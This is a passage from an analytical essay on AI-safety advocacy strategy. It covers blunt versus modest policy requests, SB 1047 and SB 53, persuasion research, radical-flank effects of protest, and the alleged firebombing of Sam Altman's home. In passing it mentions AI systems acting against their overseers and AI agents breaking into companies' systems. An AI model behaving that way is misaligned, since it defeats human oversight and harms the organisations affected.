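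Older treaties provide an example of each. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It also committed them to regular reviews of the limits, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out. The 1963 nuclear test ban, which did not cover underground tests, ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests than they had before the ban. A treaty against all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not come into force.

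The ozone treaty gave companies time to develop substitutes for the chemicals it limited, and set a date for governments to reconsider those limits. The test ban prevented most of the fallout from nuclear testing, which had alarmed people most, but the arms race continued.

Rules for tracking AI chips look more like the ozone treaty, because inspectors under a later agreement would need to know where the chips are. Kokotajlo's interim measures include chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. He also suggests limiting how companies use their computing power, for example by requiring them to devote 80% to customers and 20% to research and development. Such a limit would restrict Acme's secret project, since designing a successor counts as research. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match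 the rules.

The White House Accord looks more like the test ban. It may calm voters, but it creates no inspection agency or legal power that a later government could strengthen.

Campaigning for a stronger measure can also build support for an even stronger one. Mowshowitz describes a view that Plan A would probably fail, but that working towards it could create enough momentum for a full shutdown.

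Enforcing a law also takes political will. *The current bottleneck* argues that unless more people care about the danger, even companies that plainly break the EU's AI Act could escape meaningful penalties. It cites the weak enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act against social media companies. Even in the gradual model, a law that companies can ignore without penalty removes little or no risk.

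## Plain speech or small requests

People with the same fear of AI disagree about how to create the political will to act on it. Suppose an advocate who thinks AI may well kill everyone gets half an hour with a senator. She could say so and ask for a treaty, or she could talk about hackers and ask for an audit bill that might pass this year. In the calculations above, the better request often depended on the chance of a backlash, which supporters of the two approaches estimate very differently.

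### The case for candour

Nate Soares makes the best-known case for speaking bluntly in his MIRI essay on courage. With the replies he gave to critics, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many advocates fear superintelligence but talk to officials about something milder, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, because they expect it to go down better.
2. Officials are often quite willing to hear the real fear.
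3. The milder message wastes scarce meetings, steers officials towards the wrong remedies and sounds suspicious, because the stated danger doesn't explain the advocate's urgency.
4. Advocates should therefore name the danger they actually fear.

Soares supports the second premise with the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The result is striking, but endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban.

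He also argues that past failures are not a fair test, because advocates who seem ashamed of a belief teach their listeners to treat it as shameful. This may be true, but it makes the second premise hard to refute, since he can blame any cold reception on the speaker's manner.

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes, and he has no objection to politeness. An advocate can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, offer to explain, and meanwhile work with him wherever their interests overlap. Soares objects to people who think extinction is likely but describe it as a remote possibility worth preparing for.

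Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agrees that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but he thinks treating a contested belief as obvious makes listeners feel misunderstood. He also thinks opinion in Washington has moved almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Soares replies that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023.

Leahy and Gabe make the harsher charge that many people in AI safety are lying. They say these people privately want all progress towards AGI to stop, consider that infeasible, and publicly support something weaker so that officials will take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe count this as lying even if every sentence is true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. It also makes it harder for everyone else to be candid. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.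 If enough of that community was staying quiet for tactical reasons, it was creating the apparent consensus it felt obliged to respect, like the 55 silent members of the imaginary legislature described earlier.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, published in June 2026, Holly Elmore recalls beginning to organise the campaign group PauseAI US about three years earlier. AI safety experts in Berkeley told her then that a pause was almost impossible and that extinction was too strange a subject for politicians. Since then, Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, has called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority", and a government order has led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Elmore thinks people quickly forget that they recently found an idea unthinkable, just as many older Americans no longer remember opposing same-sex marriage.

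Her list is good evidence that experts underestimate how fast the window can move, but weaker evidence that candour moved it. Officials acted against Fable 5 because it could find software flaws, a much milder danger than extinction, and the pause that the experts called impossible still hasn't happened.

### The ratchet and the poisoned well

People who favour small requests complain that the Overton window is a misleading picture. Nobody closes a real window by trying to open it, yet a radical proposal can make a policy less acceptable. They prefer two other images. A ratchet turns one way and does not slip back, as when a modest law survives and makes the next step smaller. Poisoning the well means making a proposal so extreme that officials stop listening to the person who made it and to that person's allies. The argument has three premises:

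1. Officials have little time, so they judge an idea partly by whether the people behind it seem reasonable.
2. A radical request makes the people behind it, and their milder allies, seem unreasonable.
3. A small law is hard to reverse and makes a bigger one easier to pass.

One advocate tested the second premise informally by asking between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They disliked visitors who wasted their time or didn't understand how a law gets made, and none complained about radical ideas. This is somewhat reassuring for advocates who speak bluntly, though a policymaker who finds a visitor alarming may stop inviting them rather than complain.

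The third premise has a mixed record. Its supporters used to cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made companies report their largest training runs to the government. They expected the officials who collected the reports to gain experience and, later, more powers. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. State laws such as California's SB 53 have been more durable.

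A ratchet also takes time. Suppose an advocate's goal requires three successive laws, each of which takes two years and has a 60% chance of passing if the previous one did. The chance of getting all three is about 22%, after six years. That is better than a direct demand with a 10% chance of success this year, unless superintelligence arrives in year five, when at most two of the laws would exist.

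It is also unclear whether Congress rewards small requests. It now passes few bills, and those tend to be sweeping laws or enormous packages. But small proposals also get through as part of those packages, as with the chip bills in this year's defence bill.

### SB 1047 as a test

Both camps cite SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it with the support of three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that the legislature passed a bipartisan bill on the safe development of advanced AI, which Congress had been unable to do.

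Soares's description of the bill as a demand for annual safety reports is too dismissive, at least of the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in June 2024. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before using it at all, the developer had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Acme would therefore have had to assess its secret model before using it. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

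The attorney general could ask a court to have a model shut down or deleted if it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A first violation could bring a penalty of 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or $10 million for a $100 million model. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

Soares says the legislature then took out what little force the bill had. He concludes from the veto that the bill's supporters had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance warned that it would protect established companies from competitors. Soares thinks this shows that politicians saw the bill as an ordinary dispute about regulating an industry, because nobody had told them plainly that it was about extinction. A friend of his who helped write the bill concludes instead that it was slightly too controversial and might have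 become law if it had been watered down a little more. Shlegeris also thinks a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and he can't see which opponents it would have won over.

Cruz and Vance may have misunderstood the bill, but neither had a vote on it, and California's politicians had heard about extinction. The Assembly committee told its members that the bill would guard against people losing control of AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and an opponent of the bill, told Wiener that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The Nation (2024) quotes other members of Congress making almost the same complaint. After the veto, the Pelican Institute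 hoped in *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047* that "visions of robot apocalypse" would give way to a level-headed assessment of risks.

Modest requests do not reliably avoid a fight either. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum" and noted that it required no licences. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several prominent investors and Nancy Pelosi still opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which gives the supporters' account. The bill was also not noticeably more popular than a stronger proposal. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed, and two years later likely voters nationwide favoured the far stronger Sanders and Casar ban by 68% to 25%. The polls put different questions to different groups, but there is no sign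 in them that voters oppose a proposal for being ambitious.

Newsom's motives for the veto are uncertain. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he wanted rules based on evidence, and he said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* calls this illogical, because a broader bill would have had even less chance of passing. Astral Codex Ten suggests that he was repaying donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him fight a 2021 recall vote and apparently lobbied against the bill.

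Each of these motives fits both camps' theories:

| Possible reason for the veto | What it suggests to the candid | What it suggests to the cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom owed favours to investors | Modesty did not buy off the industry | A smaller bill would have given investors less to fight |
| He thought the evidence of danger too thin | Supporters should have explained the danger better | Supporters should have begun with proven harms |
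| He disliked a law aimed only at large models | He might have accepted a broader law | He might have accepted rules for particular uses |

A single veto could settle which theory is right only if it were much more likely under one than the other. Suppose a bill like SB 1047 had a 70% chance of failing under the candid camp's theory and a 60% chance under the cautious camp's, since ambitious bills usually fail. Someone evenly split between the theories should then move only to 54% confidence in the first. Soares himself accepts that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". Nobody can observe what Newsom would have done with a bolder or weaker bill. Even if they could, the result might not apply now, because politicians in 2024 had not yet seen AI agents break into other companies' systems.

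What happened next looks better for small requests. After the veto, *SB 1047 gets vetoed* predicted that there might be no second attempt and that other states would have nothing to imitate. Dean Ball advised supporters to split the bill into pieces, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. SB 53 included the first two and passed within a year. Other states followed, and California later addressed audits through a separate, voluntary scheme.

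But the same governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. The defeat of SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass by making it look moderate.

### Advocates who leave the danger out

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* tries to measure how often advocates mention the worst dangers. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. CeSIA searched all 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

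The search matched exact words, so it missed anyone who described the danger differently. A critic had an AI model read every submission and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised loss of control or a similar danger. MIRI, for example, described systems that their developers cannot "reliably predict, audit, or correct". The author then reread 64 submissions that CeSIA's own software had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, and found only about nine that mentioned extinction, permanent disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. Few submissions therefore discussed loss of control and very few mentioned extinction, but far more than one organisation raised the danger.

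Word counts can't show why the others were silent. Most organisations that write to the United Nations about AI probably don't expect it to kill everyone, so they aren't censoring themselves when they leave that out.

Better evidence of self-censorship comes from a joint text that about ten civil-society groups submitted to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", limits that AI must never cross. Yet their text referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks. They wanted the text to gain them access to officials, and feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. CeSIA had itself once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, a decision its head now regrets.

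The account of the joint text comes from one participant, who does not name the groups and whose think tank would benefit if funders valued advocacy more. It still suggests a practical drawback to leaving out the reason for a request. More than 200 of the 1,534 submissions asked for red lines, but under 1% gave the risk of extinction as the reason. An official who adopts a recommendation without knowing the reason for it will find it hard to defend once it becomes inconvenient.

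### What experiments can tell an advocate

The best-tested method of changing minds face to face is deep canvassing, a conversation of about ten minutes on a voter's doorstep. *The current bottleneck* puts its effect at about 0.08 standard deviations. That shift was found in field experiments that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, and it lasted at least four months. The canvassers who produced it argued for including unauthorised immigrants, exchanged personal stories with voters and avoided passing judgement. Canvassers who only made the arguments had no detectable effect.

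This effect is small. If 40% of voters support a ban on superintelligence and attitudes follow a bell curve, one such conversation with every voter would raise support to about 43%. Reaching 51% would take three or four conversations with every voter, if each worked as well as the first. *The current bottleneck* concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Funders who refuse to pay a second group to brief the same ministry may therefore be making a mistake.

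Psychologists have also tested the idea of demanding a lot in order to get a little, which they call the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders, unpaid, for two hours a week over at least two years. After everyone refused, the experimenters asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. Each group had only about two dozen students.

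This looks encouraging for campaigners who ask for a ban and hope for audits, but in a second experiment the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Cialdini's explanation was that people feel they should return a concession, and a stranger has conceded nothing. By that logic, a senator who turns down ControlAI's ban would feel no obligation to another group that asks for audits. Unlike the students in the experiment, senators also have weeks to consider, staff to consult, donors to please and lobbyists telling them that restricting AI would hand victory to China.

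Experiments on real legislators have tested the influence of their own voters. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal in 2008 and gave half the members of the state House the results for their own districts. Those members then voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents telephone randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised the probability of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points. It is easier to win votes for state bills that no powerful industry opposes than for a federal limit on AI. Still, these results suggest that showing legislators what voters in their districts think may influence them more than another argument about misalignment.

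There is very little research on messages about AI catastrophe in particular. *The current bottleneck* identifies almost no systematic work besides a 2025 report by a group called Seismic. Seismic's findings suggest that people come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and that advocates should start with those concerns.

An organiser at PauseAI tried this and gave it up. The group shared its material with Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook community of 80,000 people, and got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. In the discussion below the MIRI essay, the organiser explained that they now want extinction risk at the centre of everything PauseAI does. One unsuccessful campaign can't refute a survey, but the organiser was looking at whether people took part, which a survey of what they say about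 a message doesn't measure.

### How persuasion can backfire

Campaigners can win attention and still make good laws harder to pass, most obviously by tying AI safety to one party. After the SB 1047 veto, some supporters talked of allying with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". That has not happened in Congress so far. The members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026 included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. A ban that most voters know through Bernie Sanders could still make the issue partisan, even though most Republicans in the September poll liked the idea.

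Moral condemnation carries a similar danger. One commenter on the MIRI essay wants advocates to call people who build AGI evil, because the public will not believe in a threat to its children if nobody denounces those responsible. Another replied that this makes it harder for people to change their minds gradually. The reply seems stronger, because campaigners have gained a lot from AI company employees who resigned or spoke out.

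Companies that stand to lose money also organise against any law that threatens them, and they start with far better access to officials. *The current bottleneck* cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The AI industry openly campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress, but one commenter thinks the attacks helped him. By that commenter's account, he lost by four points when people had expected 10 or 15. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were both modest and still met industry opposition, so advocates can't avoid it just by asking for little.

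A small request can backfire if it persuades people that little more is needed. Soares thinks SB 1047 led politicians to believe that annual reports would largely solve the problem. Leahy and Gabe make the same complaint about companies' voluntary scaling policies, which let executives describe a moratorium as extreme and continued scaling as the sensible middle. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security fits this complaint well, although he used it to justify having no law at all.

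Blunt warnings carry a different risk, because an advocate loses credibility if nothing happens. How much she loses depends on the probability she gave. Suppose a listener finds her and a sceptic equally believable, and the sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%. If she says 20% and 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the listener should still think there is a 45% chance that her view was the better one. If she says 95%, that falls to about 5%. Most of the public will not make this calculation and may treat any alarming forecast as refuted. CeSIA's head therefore wants safety groups to publish predictions of smaller, checkable events in advance, so that they earn some trust before they need it.

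### Honesty as a duty

Leahy and Gabe ask whether people should be honest even if honesty raises the chance of doom, and answer yes. This is a moral claim rather than a tactical one, so experiments on persuasion couldn't disprove it. They could only measure how much influence people lose by being honest. Leahy and Gabe also believe that honesty works better, but a reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

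Their definition of lying is too broad. A commenter on their post points out that someone may want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it can pass. This person deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. The advocate in the senator's office could likewise say that she thinks AI may kill everyone and would prefer a treaty, but is asking for an audit bill because the senator can pass it this year. Soares's account of courage allows her to combine a candid statement with a small request. Bengio and Hinton did much the same when they warned of severe risks and asked for the bare minimum.

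Evasion is harder to defend when somebody asks directly. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted that line to him and then turned to the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", which was true but did not mention human extinction.

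Speaking candidly doesn't always mean making the larger request, either. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay puts the risk nearer 25% than 90% and thinks a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off, just as some Iranians who agreed that the Shah must go did not want what replaced him. This person can't honestly tell a senator that AI development should simply stop, and would have to say what kind of halt they mean.

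## Confrontational protest and its effect on moderates

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have moved beyond speeches and meetings to blocking the doors of AI companies or going on hunger strike outside them. Advocates who depend on access to officials worry that such protests will discredit everyone who shares their cause. Some protesters instead expect a blockade to make moderate advocates look reasonable to officials.

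Both sides are making predictions about the radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group raises or lowers support for moderate groups with the same goal. The sociologist Herbert Haines named it in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. He found that as militant black organisations became prominent, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP.

A group can be radical in its demands, its tactics, or both. A campaign that wants a worldwide halt to AI but holds only lawful marches is radical in its demand but not in its tactics. The reverse would be true of activists who glued themselves to a company's doors to get annual safety reports. Researchers long treated demands and tactics together, but the two seem to affect moderates differently.

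### The contrast experiments

When a radical flank helps moderates, the usual explanation is contrast. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may find a petition mild, feel closer to the people behind it and support them more. The rival prediction is that dislike of the stone-throwers spreads to the petitioners through guilt by association.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both predictions in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. The researchers varied the group's demand (better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals) and its tactics. Some participants read about peaceful marches, and others about activists who blocked traffic, poured blood on the streets and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read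 the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used peaceful ones. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two invented climate groups, the averages were 73 and 69 on a 100-point scale. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. A deep-canvassing conversation had a smaller effect, 0.08 standard deviations, but that effect lasted for months, while these were measured within minutes.

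A radical demand had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but it hurt the group that made it, whose support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 in the first experiment. Radical tactics cut the radical group's support from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained. A movement would benefit from this tradeoff only if support for its moderates mattered much more than support for its radicals, for instance because the moderates were negotiating with the government.

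These results are a reason not to ask for a ban on superintelligence mainly to make audits look mild. They don't rule the tactic out, because participants rated groups rather than bills. Politicians compare bills, as Newsom may have done with SB 1047 and SB 53.

The experiments also made the contrast between the two groups easier to see. Participants read about both in quick succession, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. No participants read about the moderates alone, so the experiments show that moderates do better alongside a radical group than alongside a peaceful one, but not that they do better than they would with no other group.

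### A motorway blockade

One real case involved Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its members disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance, so it had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November. After the protest, 1,415 of them answered again. Ostarek and colleagues published an academic article on the survey in 2024.

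Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. But support for the group tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more. Support for climate policies also rose, which the researchers attribute largely to the summit, but it did not rise more among those people. If the summit had caused the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, it would probably have produced a similar link with support for climate policies.

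Social Change Lab also found signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, but with less support among those who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth. A radical flank could therefore win moderate groups more supporters while strengthening opponents' resolve against their policies.

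### What disruption costs the cause

Two of the three researchers who ran the contrast experiments had earlier published less encouraging results. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their ideology.

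Both sets of experiments found that radical tactics reduce support for the groups that use them. The results differ on whether the tactics also reduce support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies or animal rights, possibly because their participants could reject the radicals and turn to a moderate group, an option that people who read about only one group don't have.

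Later studies mostly found less damage to the cause. Nylund and colleagues tested how 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain reacted to a peaceful rally and to a blockade with spray paint. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruption alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement or for climate action. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, an experiment with a large American sample, likewise found that civil disobedience reduced support for the activists but did not change support for the policy they wanted, an end to new oil and gas drilling.

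Clara Vandeweerdt's research found that people who saw coverage of disruptive protests generally ranked climate change as a more important issue, but the protests also caused a small backlash against specific demands (University of Copenhagen, 2025). For example, people who saw activists block a road to oppose new motorways became more likely to support the motorways.

Radicals do not always make moderates look better by comparison. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people invented newspaper articles about two protest movements. In the first experiment, with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, with 455, it lowered support for the radicals instead.

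The effect may also be brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were friendlier to the moderates than the researchers' baseline predicted. Comments were also friendlier in left-leaning outlets, but more hostile in right-leaning ones. The benefits disappeared over longer periods.

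Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies find more backlash because they measure a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, while people who see real protests repeatedly may get used to them. Most Americans have not seen a protest about superintelligence, so their reactions may be closer to those in the laboratory.

### Nonviolent protest against AI

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a worldwide pause in developing the most powerful AI and keeps its protests lawful. In June 2025 a few dozen supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI making much the same accusation. The letter made only a modest request, and a politician could sign it without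 endorsing PauseAI's radical demand for a pause.

Stop AI, a separate group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and practises civil disobedience. In 2024 and 2025 police arrested several members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The group hoped to present the danger of extinction to a jury. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify.

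The hunger strikes of September 2025 involved only a handful of people. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's office for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind but stopped sooner. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. This demand is mild because, in the stag hunt described earlier, a company already prefers to slow down when its rivals do, so it would lose nothing by promising to. A hunger strike harms only the striker, so experiments about blocked roads and smashed property are a poor guide to how people will react.

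Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, a protest with a similar demand outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though Nate Soares and Holly Elmore both spoke. Organisers also planned a march on Washington, named after Soares and Yudkowsky's book, to be held once 100,000 people had pledged to join. By one count that year, a little over 1,000 had. More people than that inside the AI companies signed the appeal for an international slowdown.

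Reporters and the public easily confuse these groups. A reader's reply to Transformer points out that PauseAI rejects the label "anti-AI activist group". PauseAI also had to condemn an April 2026 attack on Altman's home because the man police arrested had posted in its public chat forum.

### Whether AI has the conditions for a helpful flank

A confrontational group seems most likely to help moderates when the public has heard of both, can tell them apart and sees that their tactics differ. Tactics do differ in AI politics, where Stop AI blocks doors, PauseAI marches and other groups lobby.

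The public is largely unfamiliar with the AI safety movement. Before the M25 protest, 87% of respondents in the British survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half supported Friends of the Earth. But Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most people's response to the movement is "Who are you guys?" A voter who has never heard of the moderates can't find them reasonable by comparison. If a blockade is the first thing she hears about AI safety, she may judge the whole cause by it, as participants did in most of Feinberg's experiments.

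Opponents can also deliberately link moderates to radicals. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how a Conservative minister called Britain's Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" when Labour opposed new oil licences. The AI industry has ample money for similar attacks. Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political committees, says it has raised $140 million. Moderates can respond by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues think could strengthen the contrast between the two groups.

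Disruptive protest has been most successful at winning attention. In April 2023 a climate march in London drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet the press gave Just Stop Oil more attention that month. British newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the government was deciding whether to issue new licences.

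Attention could be especially valuable for a ban on superintelligence, which most voters already say they support. Suppose 68% favour it and 25% oppose it, as in the September poll, and 5% of each side would vote on this issue alone. Single-issue supporters would then outnumber single-issue opponents by 2.2% of the electorate. If protests moved two percentage points from support to opposition but raised the single-issue share of each side to 8%, that lead would grow to 3.1%. The same protests would hurt a campaign to stop all AI, which very few Americans want, because most of the newly motivated voters would oppose it.

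A campaign therefore needs the public to know which of these it wants, and Just Stop Oil largely failed at this. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 of them could say with reasonable accuracy that it opposed new production rather than all use of fossil fuels. Berglund and colleagues blame this partly on hostile coverage that left activists less and less room to explain themselves. The group's name can't have helped, and "Stop AI" invites the same misunderstanding, since a passer-by could easily think it wants to abolish chatbots.

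Disruption can also lead to harsher policing. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil when it tightened the law on protest, and courts sentenced five members to between four and five years in prison. In 2023 only 29% of Britons thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent disruption in general, but a majority in a later poll approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences. Unpopular activists can thus make the public more willing to accept penalties that also threaten other protesters.

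### A movement of ordinary members

Some campaigners think the movement needs more people before it needs bolder tactics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring hundreds of people to a protest, but conversations about extinction among rich technologists would not. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and to listen to whichever organised groups show up.

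John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains the risk of extinction to the public, imagines a family in Ohio. The father distrusts the AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and his daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman would recruit this family through the worries they already have, while also talking about extinction.

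The policy commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement about everything would end up dropping the issue of extinction. He thinks the cause's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could damage both. Readers who replied to Transformer added two more objections. One was that unemployment is a question of how society governs AI, whereas loss of control means an AI system acting against the people who oversee it. A company could share its profits with displaced workers and still lose control of its model. The other was that a movement built on left-wing causes would not influence a Republican administration, so campaigners should also appeal to conservatives' concerns.

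The November elections provided some evidence for both camps. Campaigns about everyday concerns won 40 local victories against data centres, far more than warnings of extinction have achieved at the ballot box. But those local limits don't make the models any less dangerous. Bernie Sanders looks like a better example for Sherman, since he proposed a halt to data centre construction in March and a ban on superintelligence in September. However, he had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, so his concern about extinction may have come before the campaign against data centres.

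Whether a broad coalition would reduce the danger depends on which laws it demands. Unions might support a law requiring companies to give workers notice before replacing them with AI, but that law would do nothing about Acme's secret model. They might also support Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, because slower progress would give their members more time to adapt. That law would bind Acme, and a union member could support it without believing that AI might kill anyone.

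## Violence, sabotage and state force

Nearly everyone who protests against AI does so peacefully. But early on 10 April 2026, a firebomb set a gate alight at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors say the man they charged had written about "impending extinction". The attack revived the old accusation that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence. Leading figures in the movement answer that only governments should use force, though some of the force they would allow is drastic.

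### The attack on Altman's home

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. Nobody was hurt, and officials did not say whether Altman was at home, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Most of the other published details come from the prosecution or the defence.

The Justice Department alleges in its criminal complaint that Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The press release's first sentence treats his guilt as a fact, although its last paragraphs say that a complaint "merely alleges" crimes and that he is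 presumed innocent.

State prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support.

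In July Ward said that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

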